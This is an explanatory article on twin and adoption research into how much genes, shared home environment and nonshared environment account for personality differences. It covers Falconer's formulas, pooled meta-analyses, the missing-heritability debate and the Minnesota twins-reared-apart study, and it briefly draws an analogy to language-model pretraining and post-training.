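# Behavioral genetics on the limited lasting effect of parenting on personality, and what it implies for language models

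## What twin and adoption studies measure

Behavioral genetics is the study of how differences in people's behavior relate to differences in their genes and surroundings. Researchers compare relatives whose degree of kinship is known, including twins, siblings, parents and children, and members of adoptive families. Plomin (2023), in *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, traces the first twin and adoption studies of behavior to the 1920s, when the IQ test was new. Large twin studies of personality followed in the 1970s. They found that adults who grew up in the same home are only slightly more alike in personality than their genes alone would make them, a result few psychologists had expected.

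The effects of upbringing are hard to separate from those of genes in ordinary families, because the parents supply both. In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer gives the example of depressed mothers whose children grow up to be depressed. Living with a depressed mother may have caused the children's depression, or they might have become just as depressed with adoptive mothers because of the genes they inherited. We can't tell which from the resemblance alone. Twin and adoption studies offer a way to separate the two influences.

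### Traits, variance and correlation

Most current personality research uses five broad traits, called the Big Five. Psychologists identified them by noticing which descriptions tend to apply to the same people. For instance, anxious people also tend to be fearful and depressed. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) describe the five in *Personality Genomics* as follows.

- Extraversion: being sociable and assertive, and often feeling positive emotions.
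- Agreeableness: compassion, respectfulness, trust.
- Conscientiousness: organization, productivity, responsibility.
- Neuroticism: anxiety, depression, emotional volatility.
- Openness to experience: intellectual curiosity, imagination, sensitivity to art and beauty.

Each trait is a scale with two ends, so a low score on extraversion marks an introvert. Researchers usually measure traits with questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. The Big Five are only a convenient description. They don't cover humor, and researchers often find different groupings in other languages and cultures.

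Scores on any of these traits spread out around a mean. Variance measures that spread by averaging the square of each person's distance from the mean. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If the correlation between twins is 0.5 and one twin scores ten points above the mean, the other will score, on average, five points above it.

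### Dividing the variance

Behavioral geneticists divide the variance of a trait into portions and estimate what fraction of the total each makes up. *Heritability of Personality* (Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić, 2017) sets out the basic model, in which the total variance is the sum of one genetic portion and two environmental portions. The three fractions are conventionally labeled A, C and E.

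**Heritability (A)** is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between people. The A stands for "additive", because the simplest model assumes that the effects of many genes add up. Heritability describes a population, so a heritability of 0.40 for extraversion does not mean that 40 percent of any one person's extraversion comes from their genes.

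**Shared environment (C, for "common")** is anything in their upbringing that makes people raised in the same home more alike than their shared genes alone would. It can include parents' habits, family income, neighborhood and school.

**Nonshared environment (E)** is everything non-genetic that makes people raised in one home differ. It includes friends, illnesses, accidents and chance events in the body's development, as well as measurement error. *Personality Similarity in Twins Reared Apart and Together* (Tellegen, Bouchard and colleagues, 1988) used a personality questionnaire with a known error rate. When people took it twice, thirty days apart, their scores typically correlated at 0.89. About a tenth of the variance on such a test is therefore fluctuation within a single month, and all of it is counted in E.

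*Heritability: Five Battles*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, illustrates the first definition with a thought experiment. If everyone in the world had the same DNA, eye color would vary much less than it does now, height somewhat less, and native language just as much. So heritability is high for eye color, middling for height, and zero for native language.

Turkheimer separates two meanings of "shared" environment. Siblings share an event in the objective sense if they both live through it, but in the effective sense only if it makes them more alike. The C in the model includes only effects that are shared in the second sense. If a divorce leaves one child anxious and the child's brother unusually self-reliant, its effect counts toward E because it made them less alike, even though both lived through it.

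### The twin formulas

Identical twins come from one fertilized egg and have nearly the same genes. Fraternal twins come from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people, as ordinary siblings do. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. Researchers can estimate all three fractions by comparing the two kinds of twins, without measuring genes or homes.

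Scale the scores on some trait so that their variance is 1. Treat each person's score as the sum of a genetic part, a shared-environment part and a nonshared part, each independent of the others. The variances of the parts are then A, C and E, and A + C + E = 1. Under this model the correlation between two people equals the variance of whatever they have in common. Identical twins have the whole genetic part and the whole shared-environment part in common, and nothing of the nonshared part. Writing MZ for identical (monozygotic) twins, their correlation is

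rMZ = A + C.

Fraternal (dizygotic, DZ) twins have the same shared environment in common but only half of the genetic variance, so

rDZ = ½A + C.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves rMZ − rDZ = ½A. The rest is substitution:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = rMZ − A = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

These are called Falconer's formulas. The last one works because identical twins raised together have the same genes and the same home, so any gap between their correlation and 1 must come from something other than genes or the home they share.

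If identical twins correlate at 0.46 on a trait and fraternal twins at 0.23, heritability is 2 × (0.46 − 0.23) = 0.46, shared environment is 2 × 0.23 − 0.46 = 0, and nonshared environment is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. Fraternal twins share half as much genetically and correlate half as strongly, which is what would happen if genes were the only source of the resemblance. Real personality data look much like this. Tellegen and colleagues, summarizing earlier twin research, reported correlations close to 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, regardless of the trait.

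Suppose instead that the correlations are 0.80 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. Heritability is 2 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.40, shared environment is 2 × 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.40, and nonshared environment is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The estimate for shared environment is large because the fraternal correlation is well above half the identical one. Studies of intelligence have sometimes found a smaller excess of this kind. Plomin cites a 1963 review in which the average IQ correlations were 0.87 and 0.53, which give a heritability of 0.68, a shared environment of 0.19 and a nonshared environment of 0.13.

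If the identical-twin correlation is twice the fraternal-twin correlation, the estimate of shared environment, C, is zero. If the two correlations are equal, genes contribute nothing and the home explains all of the resemblance. When the ratio exceeds two to one, C is negative, which is impossible for a real share of variance. For example, correlations of 0.50 and 0.20 give a C of −0.10. Geneticists usually read such a result as a sign of non-additive genetic effects, which depend on combinations of gene variants, so resemblance falls quickly as relatedness falls.

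Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heritability* that the usual measures of heritability are largely ill-defined when the assumptions of the underlying model fail. The most disputed of these is the equal-environments assumption, which is that other people do not make identical twins more alike than fraternal twins by treating them as identical.

### Adoptive siblings as a direct test

Adoption studies can estimate C directly, whereas twin studies estimate it by subtraction. When a couple adopts two children from different biological parents, the children are no more genetically alike than two strangers, but they grow up in the same home, so the expected correlation between them is C. If adoptive siblings correlate at 0.05 on extraversion, shared environment accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in extraversion, provided the agency did not match children to families in a way that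 made the siblings alike from the start.

The same reasoning gives an expected correlation for every kind of pair that researchers commonly study.

| Pair | In common | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | all genes, one home | A + C |
| Fraternal twins raised together | half the genes, one home | ½A + C |
| Identical twins raised apart | all genes, different homes | A |
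| Adoptive siblings | no special genetic tie, one home | C |

For intelligence, the result of the direct test depends heavily on age. According to Plomin, seven small studies of adoptive siblings in childhood found an average IQ correlation of 0.25, almost exactly matching an estimate from twins. But in 1978 Sandra Scarr and Richard Weinberg reported a correlation of −0.03 among 100 pairs of adoptive siblings aged 16 to 22, and two later studies of adoptive siblings past adolescence averaged −0.01. Sharing a home had made the children's IQs more alike, but the similarity was gone by the time they were leaving home.

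### Turkheimer's three laws

By 2000 results of this kind had piled up for so many traits that Turkheimer condensed them into three laws, with the remark that he could take no credit for discovering them. In slightly shortened form they are:

1. All human behavioral traits are heritable.
2. Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes have.
3. Genes and families together leave a substantial part of the variation in complex behavior unexplained.

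For personality, the second law is, if anything, an understatement. Schwaba and colleagues report that in twin and family studies, genes account for roughly 30 to 60 percent of the variation in personality, and shared environmental effects are typically absent. The nonshared environment accounts for the remaining 40 to 70 percent.

These estimates come from resemblance between relatives, and studies that measure DNA directly have so far accounted for much less of the variation. In September 2026, a study of up to 1.14 million people linked 7.4 to 10.6 percent of the variation in each Big Five trait to measured common gene variants, according to Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026). Schwaba and colleagues suggest that the DNA studies' method may explain the gap, since it largely misses rare variants and effects that depend on combinations of genes.

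Turkheimer did not think his laws showed that genes matter and families do not. He argued that genes seem more important partly because their total influence is easier to measure. Identical twins share the same genes, so researchers can estimate that total while knowing almost nothing about how any particular gene works. There are no "identical environmental twins", people whose experiences matched moment by moment. If there were, researchers could estimate the total influence of the environment the same way.

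Turkheimer also doubted that researchers could list what makes up the nonshared environment. He and Mary Waldron reviewed 43 studies that had measured differences in siblings' experiences, such as how their parents treated them or which friends they had, and compared those differences with how the siblings turned out. The measured differences typically explained less than 2 percent of the variance, although nonshared environment, as the formulas define it, accounted for around half. Turkheimer concluded that most of E is the unsystematic result of countless events, including events that siblings go through together. If he is right, families could have real effects on children even when C is near zero, as long as those effects differ unpredictably from child to child.

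### What the claim about parenting says

"Parenting has little lasting effect on personality" therefore means only that, within a population, differences between the homes people grew up in account for very little of why some adults are more anxious or more sociable than others. In Byrnes's example, knowing whether adoptive parents divorced, moved around a lot or chose a private school would barely help someone predict whether their adopted baby will become a neurotic adult.

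A twin study of ordinary homes cannot show whether children need parents. Byrnes illustrates why with the example of arms. Genes build arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low because almost everybody has two, and most of the exceptions are presumably due to accidents. Similarly, if nearly every child in a sample has someone to feed, hold and talk to them, that care adds next to nothing to the differences between them as adults, even if each would have fared badly without it. The findings apply only to the range of parenting found in ordinary homes in the populations studied, which excludes severe neglect and abuse. Even within that range, the share of variance a factor explains does not measure the size of its effect on one person.

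A simulation by Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, shows how much the choice of population matters. Twin studies within single countries find that the shared environment explains essentially none of the variation in life satisfaction. The researchers generated 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal pairs for each of 157 countries, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.19 within every country, which implies no shared environmental effect. They also gave each country its actual average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, ranging from about 2.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. When they pooled all the pairs without changing any of them, the correlations rose to 0.50 and 0.34, because twins share a country and countries differ in average satisfaction. The shared environment now accounted for 19 percent of the variance, and heritability fell from 0.38 to 0.31.

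Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, argues that this dependence on the population is not a defect, because people who ask how genetic a trait is are always asking about differences within some group they have in mind. He adds that the contribution of the nonshared environment can vary from group to group, just as heritability can. The same is true of the shared environment. A C near zero among adults from ordinary homes in rich countries is informative about those adults, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to a child in a home unlike any in the sample.

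### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training for a language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots. In this phase the model learns to predict a vast body of text. Post-training is the later training, on examples, ratings or rewards, that turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Some people who study language models cite the twin and adoption findings because they see post-training as a kind of upbringing and suspect that, like parenting, it has a smaller and shallower effect than what came before it.

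## Twins raised together

In 1976 the psychologists John Loehlin and Robert Nichols published one of the first large twin studies of personality. The twins in the study had taken the National Merit Scholarship test, an exam for American high-school students. According to Plomin, the researchers had cognitive data on 3,000 pairs and extensive data on personality and interests for 850. They measured personality with the California Psychological Inventory, a long questionnaire with separate scales for traits such as sociability and self-control.

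Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins by roughly the same margin across the questionnaire's scales. Loehlin and Nichols remarked on this "curious uniformity", since one might expect genes to matter more for some traits than for others. One reason may be that many of the scales measure the same few broad traits. Tellegen and colleagues point out that the scales overlap in content and even share items.

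Bratko and colleagues list a later analysis of 807 pairs from the same sample, with average correlations across the Big Five of 0.52 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins. Falconer's formulas give a heritability of 0.44, a shared environment of 0.08 and a nonshared environment of 0.48. With only 317 fraternal pairs, a shared environment of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Eaves and Young had already fitted three models to the sample's scores for extraversion and neuroticism in 1981. A model with no genetic effects did not fit the scores of either men or women. A model with genes and nonshared environment fitted both sexes with the same estimates, and adding a shared environment did not improve the fit.

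### Does treating twins alike make them alike?

Loehlin and Nichols also tested the effects of upbringing directly. If similar treatment produces similar personalities, identical twins whose parents dressed them alike should have more similar personalities than identical twins whose parents did not. The researchers compared pairs on this and other experiences and found almost no such difference. More similar experiences could explain only a small fraction of the resemblance between identical twins.

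They called the overall pattern "perplexing" because environment seemed to account for at least half of the variance in personality, yet twins from the same family shared almost none of the environmental influences responsible. In their words, "Attempts to treat twins alike do not lead to greater similarity between them." The estimate of half overstates the effect of experience because it includes measurement error and passing fluctuations.

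The check also compares only parents who treated their two twins alike with parents who did not. It does not compare warm homes with cold ones, since a mother who is warm to both twins and a mother who is cold to both each treat their twins alike. That kind of difference between homes would show up only in C, the estimate of shared environment.

### Pooled estimates

Polderman and colleagues (2015) carried out the largest pooling of twin studies, combining 2,748 publications on almost 18,000 traits, from blood pressure to school grades. The studies covered 14.5 million twin pairs, many of them counted more than once. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review, reports that the average heritability was 0.49 and the average shared environment 0.17. Polderman and colleagues nevertheless judged their data "inconsistent with substantial influences from shared environment or non-additive genetic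 variation".

The estimate of shared environment depends partly on how it is calculated. For cognitive traits, Falconer's formulas gave a heritability of 0.55 and a shared environment of 0.10, while fitted models gave 0.47 and 0.18. Researchers often build such models so that the shared-environment estimate (C) cannot fall below zero, which Byrnes criticizes. Replacing small negative estimates with zeros before averaging would make the average too high, which may explain some of the difference.

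The standard source on personality alone is a 2015 meta-analysis by Tena Vukasović, Bratko and colleagues. They found 134 studies and kept 62 independent estimates, all from self-report questionnaires. *A meta-analysis on personality heritability* (2015), a summary of the same work, reports an average heritability of 0.40. Neither gender nor the choice of personality model made a significant difference to heritability, but study design did, with twin studies giving 0.47 and family and adoption studies giving 0.22.

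In 2017 the group went back to the same literature and pooled the correlations themselves.

| Pair | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together | 0.47 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Fraternal twins raised together | 0.20 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Mother and child | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Father and child | 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.16 |

Falconer's formulas give a heritability of 0.54 and a shared environment estimate (C) of −0.07. C is below zero in 26 of the 35 samples of twins raised together that Bratko and colleagues list, so the negative value is not due to a single odd study. C is exactly zero in one more sample and at most 0.08 in the remaining eight. In the Swedish samples, which total more than 12,000 pairs, it is −0.05 for men and −0.06 for women.

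Most of these twins lived in Western Europe, North America or Australia. A South Korean sample had similar correlations, 0.42 and 0.17, but there is little evidence from South America, Africa or the rest of Asia.

### Changes with age

*Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) combined 24 studies that had followed siblings over time. The studies included 21,057 pairs, covering six degrees of kinship and ages from infancy to old age. A later chapter, *Theoretical Concepts in the Genetics of Personality Development* (Tucker-Drob and Briley, 2017), puts the heritability of personality at about 70 percent in early childhood, 50 percent by late adolescence and 35 percent by late adulthood. The share of variation due to the nonshared environment rises from 30 to 65 percent over the same period.

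This analysis has no curve for shared environment because the researchers left it out of the model, on the grounds that it "tend[s] to be absent at all ages". They also warn that nearly all the data on very young children come from parents, who may exaggerate the differences between their children. Such exaggeration makes fraternal twins look less alike than they are, which inflates estimates of heritability and would hide an effect of the home.

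Their results on stability bear more directly on whether the effects of early upbringing last. Stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times, here an average of 5.6 years apart. It rose from about 0.35 in infancy to 0.65 by age 30 and 0.70 in late adulthood. Genes contributed about 0.35 to the correlation at every age. The nonshared environment contributed nothing in infancy and about 0.35 by late adulthood, so it accounts for the whole increase.

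Tucker-Drob and Briley illustrate this by imagining a population in which everyone has an identical twin. A girl's extraversion at five would predict her twin's extraversion at fifteen almost as well as her own, because whatever had made the two girls different at five would have mostly worn off. They conclude that random events in early life, such as illnesses and car crashes, play no major part in keeping personality stable. But by adulthood, things that set twins apart, perhaps jobs, partners and friends, leave differences that persist for years.

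The role of the home changes much more clearly with age for problem behavior. *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems* reports that the shared environment accounted for 44 percent of the variance in conduct problems among twins aged nine and ten, and genes for 43 percent. In adolescence and adulthood, the shared environment accounted for none of the variance. The home can therefore have a large effect on how children behave while they live in it. Adoption studies found the same pattern for IQ.

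### The equal-environments assumption

All of these estimates rest on the equal-environments assumption. Suppose it is false, and treating twins as identical adds an amount T to the correlation between them. The correlations become

rMZ = A + C + T

rDZ = ½A + C.

Falconer's formulas omit T, so they overestimate heritability by 2T, since 2(rMZ − rDZ) = A + 2T, and underestimate shared environment by T, since 2rDZ − rMZ = C − T.

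A modest T could hide a real effect of the home. If A is 0.30, C is 0.10 and T is 0.10, then identical twins correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.25. These are the textbook correlations for personality, and a researcher would conclude from them that heritability is 0.50 and the home has no effect.

The assumption can hold even if parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Byrnes gives the example of a strong-willed child whose parents respond by being strict. Identical twins are more likely than fraternal twins to be equally strong-willed, so their parents will more often treat them the same. But the twins' genes produced that treatment, and heritability by definition includes effects that genes have through other people. The assumption fails only if parents treat twins alike because they know the twins are identical.

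Some parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical or fraternal, and researchers have used these mistakes to test the assumption that identical twins aren't more alike just because they are treated more alike. If the parents' belief made the difference, identical twins whose parents thought they were fraternal would be about as different as fraternal twins. According to Turkheimer, whom Byrnes quotes, such tests generally support the assumption as "at least reasonable". He still advises "a dose of skepticism" and thinks nobody should obsess over the second decimal of a heritability estimate.

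Loehlin and Nichols's question about clothes is a second test, since dressing twins alike is something parents do because the twins are identical. Being dressed alike made almost no difference. A third test comes from identical twins raised apart, who had no shared parents to treat them alike. Their pooled correlation is 0.45, close to the 0.47 for those raised together. Together these results make a large T unlikely, but they are not precise enough to rule out a T of a few hundredths. A T that small matters little for heritability but a good deal for C, which is itself close to zero.

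### Non-additive effects

The identical-twin correlation for personality is usually more than twice the fraternal one. In the earlier example, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.20, and C came out negative. The formulas also give a heritability of 0.60 for that example, which is impossible because identical twins, who have the same genes, correlate at only 0.50.

Most geneticists respond by adding a term, D, for non-additive effects. Identical twins have every combination of gene variants in common. Fraternal twins share half of their variants but only about a quarter of the pairs of variants, so

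rMZ = A + D + C

rDZ = ½A + ¼D + C.

The model now has three unknowns but only two equations, so researchers have to assume a value for one unknown. They usually set C to zero. Correlations of 0.50 and 0.20 then give A = 0.30 and D = 0.20, so the two genetic effects together account for half of the variance. But other values of C fit the correlations equally well.

| Assumed C | A | D | All genetic effects |
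|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Non-additive effects lower the estimate of C and a real effect of the home raises it, so an estimate of zero or below may reflect both. In this example, the home could account for up to a tenth of the variance without any sign of it in the twin correlations. If the non-additive effects depend on combinations of three variants, fraternal twins share only about an eighth of those combinations, and the upper limit on C rises to 0.16.

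Correlations between other relatives help to choose between the rows. Parents pass on single variants, but combinations of variants break up in each generation, so D adds almost nothing to the resemblance between parent and child. With C at zero, the pooled correlations of 0.47 and 0.20 give A = 0.33 and D = 0.14. Parents and children should then correlate at half of A, or about 0.17. If all genetic effects were additive, they should correlate at about 0.24. The observed values are 0.14 and 0.13, and some shortfall is expected because parents and children usually answer the questionnaires at very different ages.

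This is also why many researchers attribute the gap between heritability estimates from twin studies (0.47) and from family and adoption studies (0.22) to non-additive genetic effects. Bratko and colleagues consider these effects the most relevant explanation in theory. *The genetics of neuroticism* gives the same explanation and reports a heritability of 48 percent for neuroticism, based on 29,496 twin pairs.

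The evidence for these effects is indirect, however, and has long been disputed. Tellegen and colleagues describe a Swedish study of twins' extended families in which additive effects were close to zero for four of six personality measures. A critic then showed that a purely additive model with a heritability of about 0.50 fitted the same data. Schwaba and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires may create part of the pattern. For example, a woman with a very outgoing twin sister may call herself shy by comparison. If fraternal twins do this more than identical twins, the fraternal correlation will be too low, and so will the estimated effect of the shared environment (C).

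### Genes that matter only in some homes

A gene may have an effect in one kind of home and none in another. Schwaba and colleagues give the example of a genetic tendency to seek thrills, which is more strongly related to antisocial behavior in teenagers whose homes are permissive. Twin models count such an interaction as genetic, although it also depends on the home.

Sasha Gusev, a geneticist and a leading critic of twin studies, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, a collection of replies to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, that twin studies can count an effect of the home as genetic when it depends on a child's genes. Suppose children develop a peanut allergy only if they have a certain gene variant and grow up in a home where babies never eat peanuts. Identical twins share the variant and the home, so they correlate perfectly.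 Fraternal twins share the home but often not the variant, so their correlation is about half as high. The twin-study formulas then give a heritability of 100 percent and no effect of shared environment, even though parents could prevent every case by feeding their babies peanuts.

The formulas attribute the home's effect entirely to genes only if the variant is rare. If half of all children have the variant, half of all homes avoid peanuts, and fraternal twins correlate at 0.5 for the variant, then fraternal twins correlate at 0.67 for the allergy. The formulas then give a heritability of 0.67 and a shared environment (C) of 0.33. Alexander makes the same objection in general terms. If homes have large effects, some of those effects should not depend on genes, and those would show up in C. For C to be near zero for every personality trait, the effects of each kind of home would have to cancel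 out almost exactly across children with different genes.

His other objections are weaker for personality than for the traits he mainly had in mind. He argues that adoption studies agree with twin studies, but for personality, family and adoption studies give heritability estimates about half as large as twin studies do. He also argues that resemblance falls in a straight line as kinship becomes more distant, but for personality it falls faster than that. Finally, he argues that heritability rises as people get older and leave their parents' influence behind, but the heritability of personality declines with age.

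Identical twins raised apart are better evidence here. If genes worked differently in different homes, these twins should be clearly less alike than identical twins raised together. The pooled correlations, 0.45 for twins raised apart and 0.47 for twins raised together, suggest very little interaction of this kind. But the interval for twins raised apart is wide, from 0.27 to 0.62, so a moderate amount is also possible.

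### Who fills in the questionnaire

The pooled estimates rest on self-reports, so they would miss any effect of the home that other people can see but the twins do not report. *Personality and peer groups in adolescence* describes a study that used teachers' ratings instead. Genes accounted for 56 percent of the variance on average, the shared environment for 11 percent and the nonshared environment for 32 percent. The effect of the home was clearest for conscientiousness and agreeableness at ages 11 and 14. When the researchers isolated the part of each trait that stayed constant over the years, the shared environment's average contribution rose to 18 percent, mostly because this removed random error.

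Studies in which observers rated people's behavior have also found some effect of shared environment, so the near-zero estimates may be partly due to self-report. But the teachers were rating adolescents, most of whom would still have been living with their parents, and the home's effects on conduct and IQ are also largest at that age or earlier. The teachers' ratings cannot show whether the 11 percent persists into adulthood.

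Better measurement does not always raise the estimated effect of the home. Schwaba and colleagues cite research in which combining several people's ratings of the same person raised the estimate of heritability. Averaging reduces measurement error, which counts as nonshared environment, so everything else accounts for a larger share of the variance.

### Checking against DNA

Since about 2010, researchers have been able to estimate heritability without twins. They measure hundreds of thousands of common gene variants in unrelated people and test whether people who share slightly more of them also have slightly more similar personalities. Unrelated people grew up in different homes, so this method needs no assumption about how parents treat twins.

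The first results were imprecise. Power and Pluess (2015), in *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*, studied 5,011 European adults and estimated a heritability of 15 percent for neuroticism and 21 percent for openness, each with a standard error of 8 points. They found no significant heritability for extraversion. Schwaba and colleagues, using samples a hundred times larger, now estimate a typical heritability of about 10 percent, ranging from 5 to 15. Estimates from twin studies are three to six times as high. Geneticists call the difference "missing heritability".

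Some of the gap comes from poor measurement. Twin researchers usually give long questionnaires, while a DNA study with half a million participants may include only a dozen questions about a trait, or just one. Short tests contain more error, which lowers heritability estimates. Rare variants and gene combinations, which DNA studies largely miss, would account for more of the gap.

Height is an encouraging precedent. Bratko and colleagues report twin estimates of its heritability as high as 90 percent, when the genetic variants researchers had identified explained only about 10 percent of the variation. Counting all common variants together raised the explained share to 45 percent, and later work has brought it closer to the twin estimates.

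Lei and colleagues argue that the two kinds of study may be estimating different quantities. They simulated a yes-or-no trait that appears when the combined effect of two genes and chance passes a threshold. Its heritability was 0.14 if they counted only additive effects, 0.30 if they counted all genetic effects, and 0.38 if they used the twin formula. The researchers had built the population themselves, so the estimates differed because of the definitions and not because any genetic effects were missing.

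### Comparing siblings' DNA

A link between a gene variant and a trait can also arise from upbringing. Sociable parents may pass on variants that make their children sociable, and they may also often have guests over. If growing up around guests makes children outgoing, that effect will appear in a DNA study as an effect of the variants.

Comparing siblings solves this problem. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's variants, so siblings differ genetically by chance while growing up in the same home. If one sister has more of the variants associated with extraversion and is also more extraverted, the home they share cannot be the reason. Researchers can also study the variants that parents did not pass on. These can affect a child only through the environment, such as how the parents behave toward the child.

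Links between genes and educational attainment, depressive symptoms or antisocial behavior often shrink in comparisons within families, which suggests that family background contributed to them. Links between genes and the Big Five hardly change. Schwaba and colleagues report that heritability is at most slightly lower within families than in the general population. Within-family and population studies also point to nearly the same variants, with small but significant discrepancies for neuroticism and agreeableness. Genetic scores, which add up the effects of many variants, predict personality differences between siblings as strongly as those between strangers.

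The DNA studies found no sign that parents whose genes incline them to a trait also instill it through the home they provide. This agrees with the twin studies and does not depend on their assumptions. But it covers only parenting that correlates with the measured genetic variants. If some parents are strict because of their religion or a book they read, comparisons of siblings' DNA would not detect the effect of that strictness on their children's personalities, even if it were large.

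### The dispute over missing heritability

The gap became a subject of public argument in 2025, after Alexander published a long essay about it. Gusev thinks the twin estimates are largely at fault. In his view, a plausible and simple explanation is that genes and homes interact a lot and the equal-environments assumption partly fails. He also distrusts the method because its results vary so much. In one study of three national samples, the heritability of IQ was 0.24 in Denmark, 0.36 in the United States and 0.98 in Sweden. He does say, though, that genes have direct effects on essentially every trait.

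A study by Tan and colleagues separated the direct effects of people's own genes from the effects of family background. Turkheimer took 17 traits from the study that he classed as behavioral and found that their median heritability was 4.8 percent. He asked how different the history of the field would have been if studies in the 1980s had kept finding a heritability of around 5 percent. In his view, DNA makes a real but fairly minor contribution to differences in behavior among people without an identical twin.

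Alexander defended the twin studies by pointing out that schizophrenia has the same kind of gap. Twin studies put its heritability at about 80 percent, estimates from common variants put it at about 25 percent, and the best genetic scores predict about 10 percent of the variation. Few people conclude from this that schizophrenia is mostly a product of upbringing. He sees no good reason for critics who accept the twin estimates for schizophrenia to reject those for other traits.

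Byrnes thinks the gap has no single explanation. For height, blood pressure and probably IQ, he blames the limits of current DNA studies, which he expects to shrink as samples grow and methods reach rarer variants. For personality, where the gap is larger, he mostly blames non-additive effects. He thinks personality depends on interactions among many genes, so adding up their separate effects will never account for most of what identical twins have in common. Gusev replies to such arguments that there is very little direct evidence of interactions between genes. He concedes that twin and adoption studies imply a great many of them, and calls this another discrepancy nobody understands.

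For personality, Byrnes has the better case. If genetic effects are non-additive, the identical-twin correlation should be more than twice the fraternal one, correlations between parents and children should be low, and identical twins raised apart should still resemble each other strongly. The data show all three. Interactions between genes and homes could also explain the low parent-child correlations, because parents and children grew up in different homes. But these interactions would not push the identical-twin correlation above twice the fraternal one, and they would make identical twins raised apart less alike. The personality estimates also vary less than the IQ figures. In the 35 samples that Bratko and colleagues list, the identical-twin correlation stays between 0.37 and 0.60. However, Byrnes has no study that identifies the gene combinations themselves. With thousands of variants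 of tiny effect, there are too many possible combinations to test with current samples.

The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence for an effect of parenting. Rare variants, gene combinations and short questionnaires could all widen it without making the home any more important. Only unequal treatment of twins and interactions between genes and homes would allow for an effect of parents, and neither looks large for personality. Twin data do allow for a small effect, because non-additive genes could be masking a shared environment of up to about 0.10, close to the estimate from teachers' ratings. Adding more twins of the same two kinds would not resolve this, because two correlations cannot determine three unknowns.

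## Twins raised apart in Minnesota

Identical twins who grew up in different homes add a third equation. They share their genes but not a home, so their correlation should be A + D, while the correlation for identical twins raised together is A + D + C. Subtracting one from the other gives

C = r(together) − r(apart).

If the home matters, identical twins raised together should be more alike than identical twins raised apart, and the difference between the two correlations is the share of variance due to the shared environment. Non-additive genetic effects can't mask the shared environment's effect, because they cancel out in the subtraction. The method also doesn't need the equal-environments assumption, because if parents make identical twins more alike by treating them as identical, the difference gets larger.

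Such twins are rare. The psychologist Thomas Bouchard began looking for them in 1979, when he started the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. Each pair spent a week taking psychological and medical tests. The study ended in 2000 with 81 identical and 56 fraternal pairs, according to Jay Joseph, a psychologist and longtime critic of twin research, in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 “Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart” IQ Study* (2022).

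### The 1988 personality study

Tellegen and colleagues, including Bouchard, compared 44 identical and 27 fraternal pairs from this study with 217 identical and 114 fraternal pairs raised together. As far as they knew, nobody had given all four kinds of twins the same personality questionnaire before. Half of the separated pairs had been separated by about ten weeks of age, and all of them by four and a half years. The median time before they met again was 34 years.

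The Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire has eleven basic scales, including Achievement, Aggression and Harm Avoidance. Tellegen designed them to overlap as little as possible, so each is a fairly separate test. Three broader scales combine them. Positive Emotionality is close to extraversion, Negative Emotionality to neuroticism, and Constraint to conscientiousness. The researchers adjusted all scores for age and sex, since twins of the same age and sex would otherwise score more alike for that reason alone.

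| Scale | Identical, together | Identical, apart | Fraternal, together | Fraternal, apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 basic scales | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Positive Emotionality | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Negative Emotionality | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Constraint | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The average gap in similarity between identical twins raised together and those raised apart is 0.035 before rounding. The twins raised together were more alike on six of the basic scales and less alike on the other five. Many psychologists had expected a much larger gap. Tellegen and colleagues quote a 1981 textbook in which Walter Mischel invited students to imagine the "enormous differences" between identical twins raised in two different families.

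The researchers then fitted six models to the data. The two without genetic effects failed on all fourteen scales. A model with additive genetic effects and nonshared environment fitted eleven. Adding a shared environment raised that to twelve, and adding non-additive genetic effects instead raised it to thirteen. Only the full model, with all four components, fitted every scale. Its heritability estimates averaged 0.48.

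Its estimates of shared environment averaged 0.07, and five of them were exactly zero. The model did not allow negative values, so 0.07 is probably a little too high. The age difference between the two groups of twins may also exaggerate the effect of the home. The separated twins were about 41 on average, while those raised together were in their late teens or early twenties, and identical twins tend to become less alike as they age.

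### Sociability

The shared home had a statistically significant effect on two scales, Positive Emotionality (0.22) and Social Closeness (0.19). Social Closeness is one of the scales that make up Positive Emotionality, so the two findings overlap. Tellegen and colleagues suggest that a warm, talkative family brings out warmth in all its members. One person's dominance, by contrast, invites another's submission, and a scale for dominance showed no significant effect of the home.

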